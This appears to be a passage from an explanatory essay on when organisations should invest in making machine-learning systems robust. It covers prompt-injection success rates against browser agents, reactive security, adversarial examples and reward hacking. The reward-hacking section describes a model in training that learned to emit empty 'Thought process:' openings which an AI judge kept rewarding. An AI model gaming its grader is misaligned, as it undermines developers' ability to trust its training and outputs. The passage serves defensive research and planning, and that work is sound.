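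One year may be a reasonable lead time for protecting agents against known attacks. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, 23.6% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded when the agent had no protective measures. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in the test set developed for the agent's pilot release succeeded against three newer models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, one of them, Claude Opus 5, also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against an earlier model. However, attackers who study a particular defence may succeed more often than the attacks in a company's standard tests.

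Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects some risk to remain whatever product a company buys. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The agency suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

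Limiting what the agent may do is also much quicker than making its model robust. If the three successful attacks a year in the table were all unauthorised payments, a $1,000 limit on each payment would cut the annual loss from $150,000 to at most $3,000.

### The case against waiting for attacks

Waiting for attacks before deciding what to defend works well under some conditions. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget to the route the attacker used. Over enough rounds, this holds down the attacker's return on investment almost as well as the best fixed plan made with complete knowledge of the system. The defender also spends nothing on routes that nobody attacks.

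Gilmer and colleagues also point out that defenders have an advantage if attackers commit to a method first, because defenders can then collect examples of it and train a new model on them. Defenders lose this advantage if attackers can adjust their method to each new model.

Barth and colleagues' result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move money and staff without penalty, and that the defender can see past attacks. The fraud model comes close to meeting these conditions, since the company can survive one bad payment, move analysts to a new kind of fraud, and learn about many successful attacks from chargebacks. The sign readers don't meet them, because the first successful attack could kill someone and engineers can't quickly turn a staff budget into new sensors on 500 cars.

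Attacks with the same expected loss can differ in whether a company would survive them. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $1 million a year, the same as 10,000 frauds a year of $100 each. A company worth $200 million could pay for the frauds every year, but the $1 billion loss would bankrupt it. For a loss that large, the company should set a maximum acceptable probability as well as comparing expected losses.

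Some defences also take much longer to develop than attackers take to adopt a published attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that researchers described the weakness of image classifiers in 2013 and that the best classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade later. With one leading defence, a classifier correctly labelled 74% of ordinary images but only 43% of slightly altered ones. Better overall performance had not solved the problem either. An attacking program beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games, despite being trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train its opponent.

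FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it later and 35% that they never would. These are personal judgements from 2023, and recent progress with browser agents is a reason to be somewhat more hopeful. But an operator who needs a robust image model still can't assume one will be available soon after attacks begin.

### Pressure without an attacker

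Some models need to be robust even if nobody attacks them. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, training can push the language model towards it, which researchers call reward hacking.

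*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. The model ended up producing short openings such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, and the AI judge kept rewarding them.

Gilmer and colleagues regard adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Tamber and colleagues treat the model in training as an adversary of its reward model. Nobody deliberately attacks the system during this training, so the attempt rate, as defined for forecasting, is zero. But the share of answers that exploit a flaw can start near zero and grow because training rewards them. A forecast of human attacks therefore doesn't help determine how robust a reward model needs to be.

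FAR.AI judged the risk to be highest when training directly rewards a system for getting a good score from a helper model. It judged the risk to be lower when the system learns by copying human examples, or when the helper only checks a finished system, because training then creates less incentive to exploit the helper.

Robust training has helped with this problem. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a model to find bad answers that a reward model would score highly. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, some of which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. They added about 1,000 of these examples to the reward model's training data and retrained it. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and language models could be trained for three times as many steps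 without reward hacking.

### Limited resources

These arguments can't justify preparing fully for every possible attack, because money and staff are limited and anyone can imagine a catastrophic attack that would take years to defend against. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 companies in the 2020 survey were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Robust training can also make a system less safe. If 500 robotaxis read 10 million signs a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy to protect against perhaps one attack would mean 100,000 more misread signs. Other parts of the car would catch many of these mistakes, but even a small share left uncaught could do more harm than the attack.

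An operator can often prepare without paying for the whole defence. The robotaxi company could record suspicious sign readings, make sure it can update every car remotely, and test a fallback such as a map of known stop signs. Suppose this cut the lead time from three years to six months. If attempts then rose tenfold, the loss during the lead time would fall from $1,000,000 to about $167,000. If such a rise had a 5% chance of happening each year, the preparation would be worth up to about $42,000 a year, plus whatever the company would pay to make a fatal crash less likely.

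Limited resources are a weaker objection to making reward models robust. Bukharin and colleagues needed no extra human labelling for their new examples, and reward hacking can ruin a training run the developer has already paid for.
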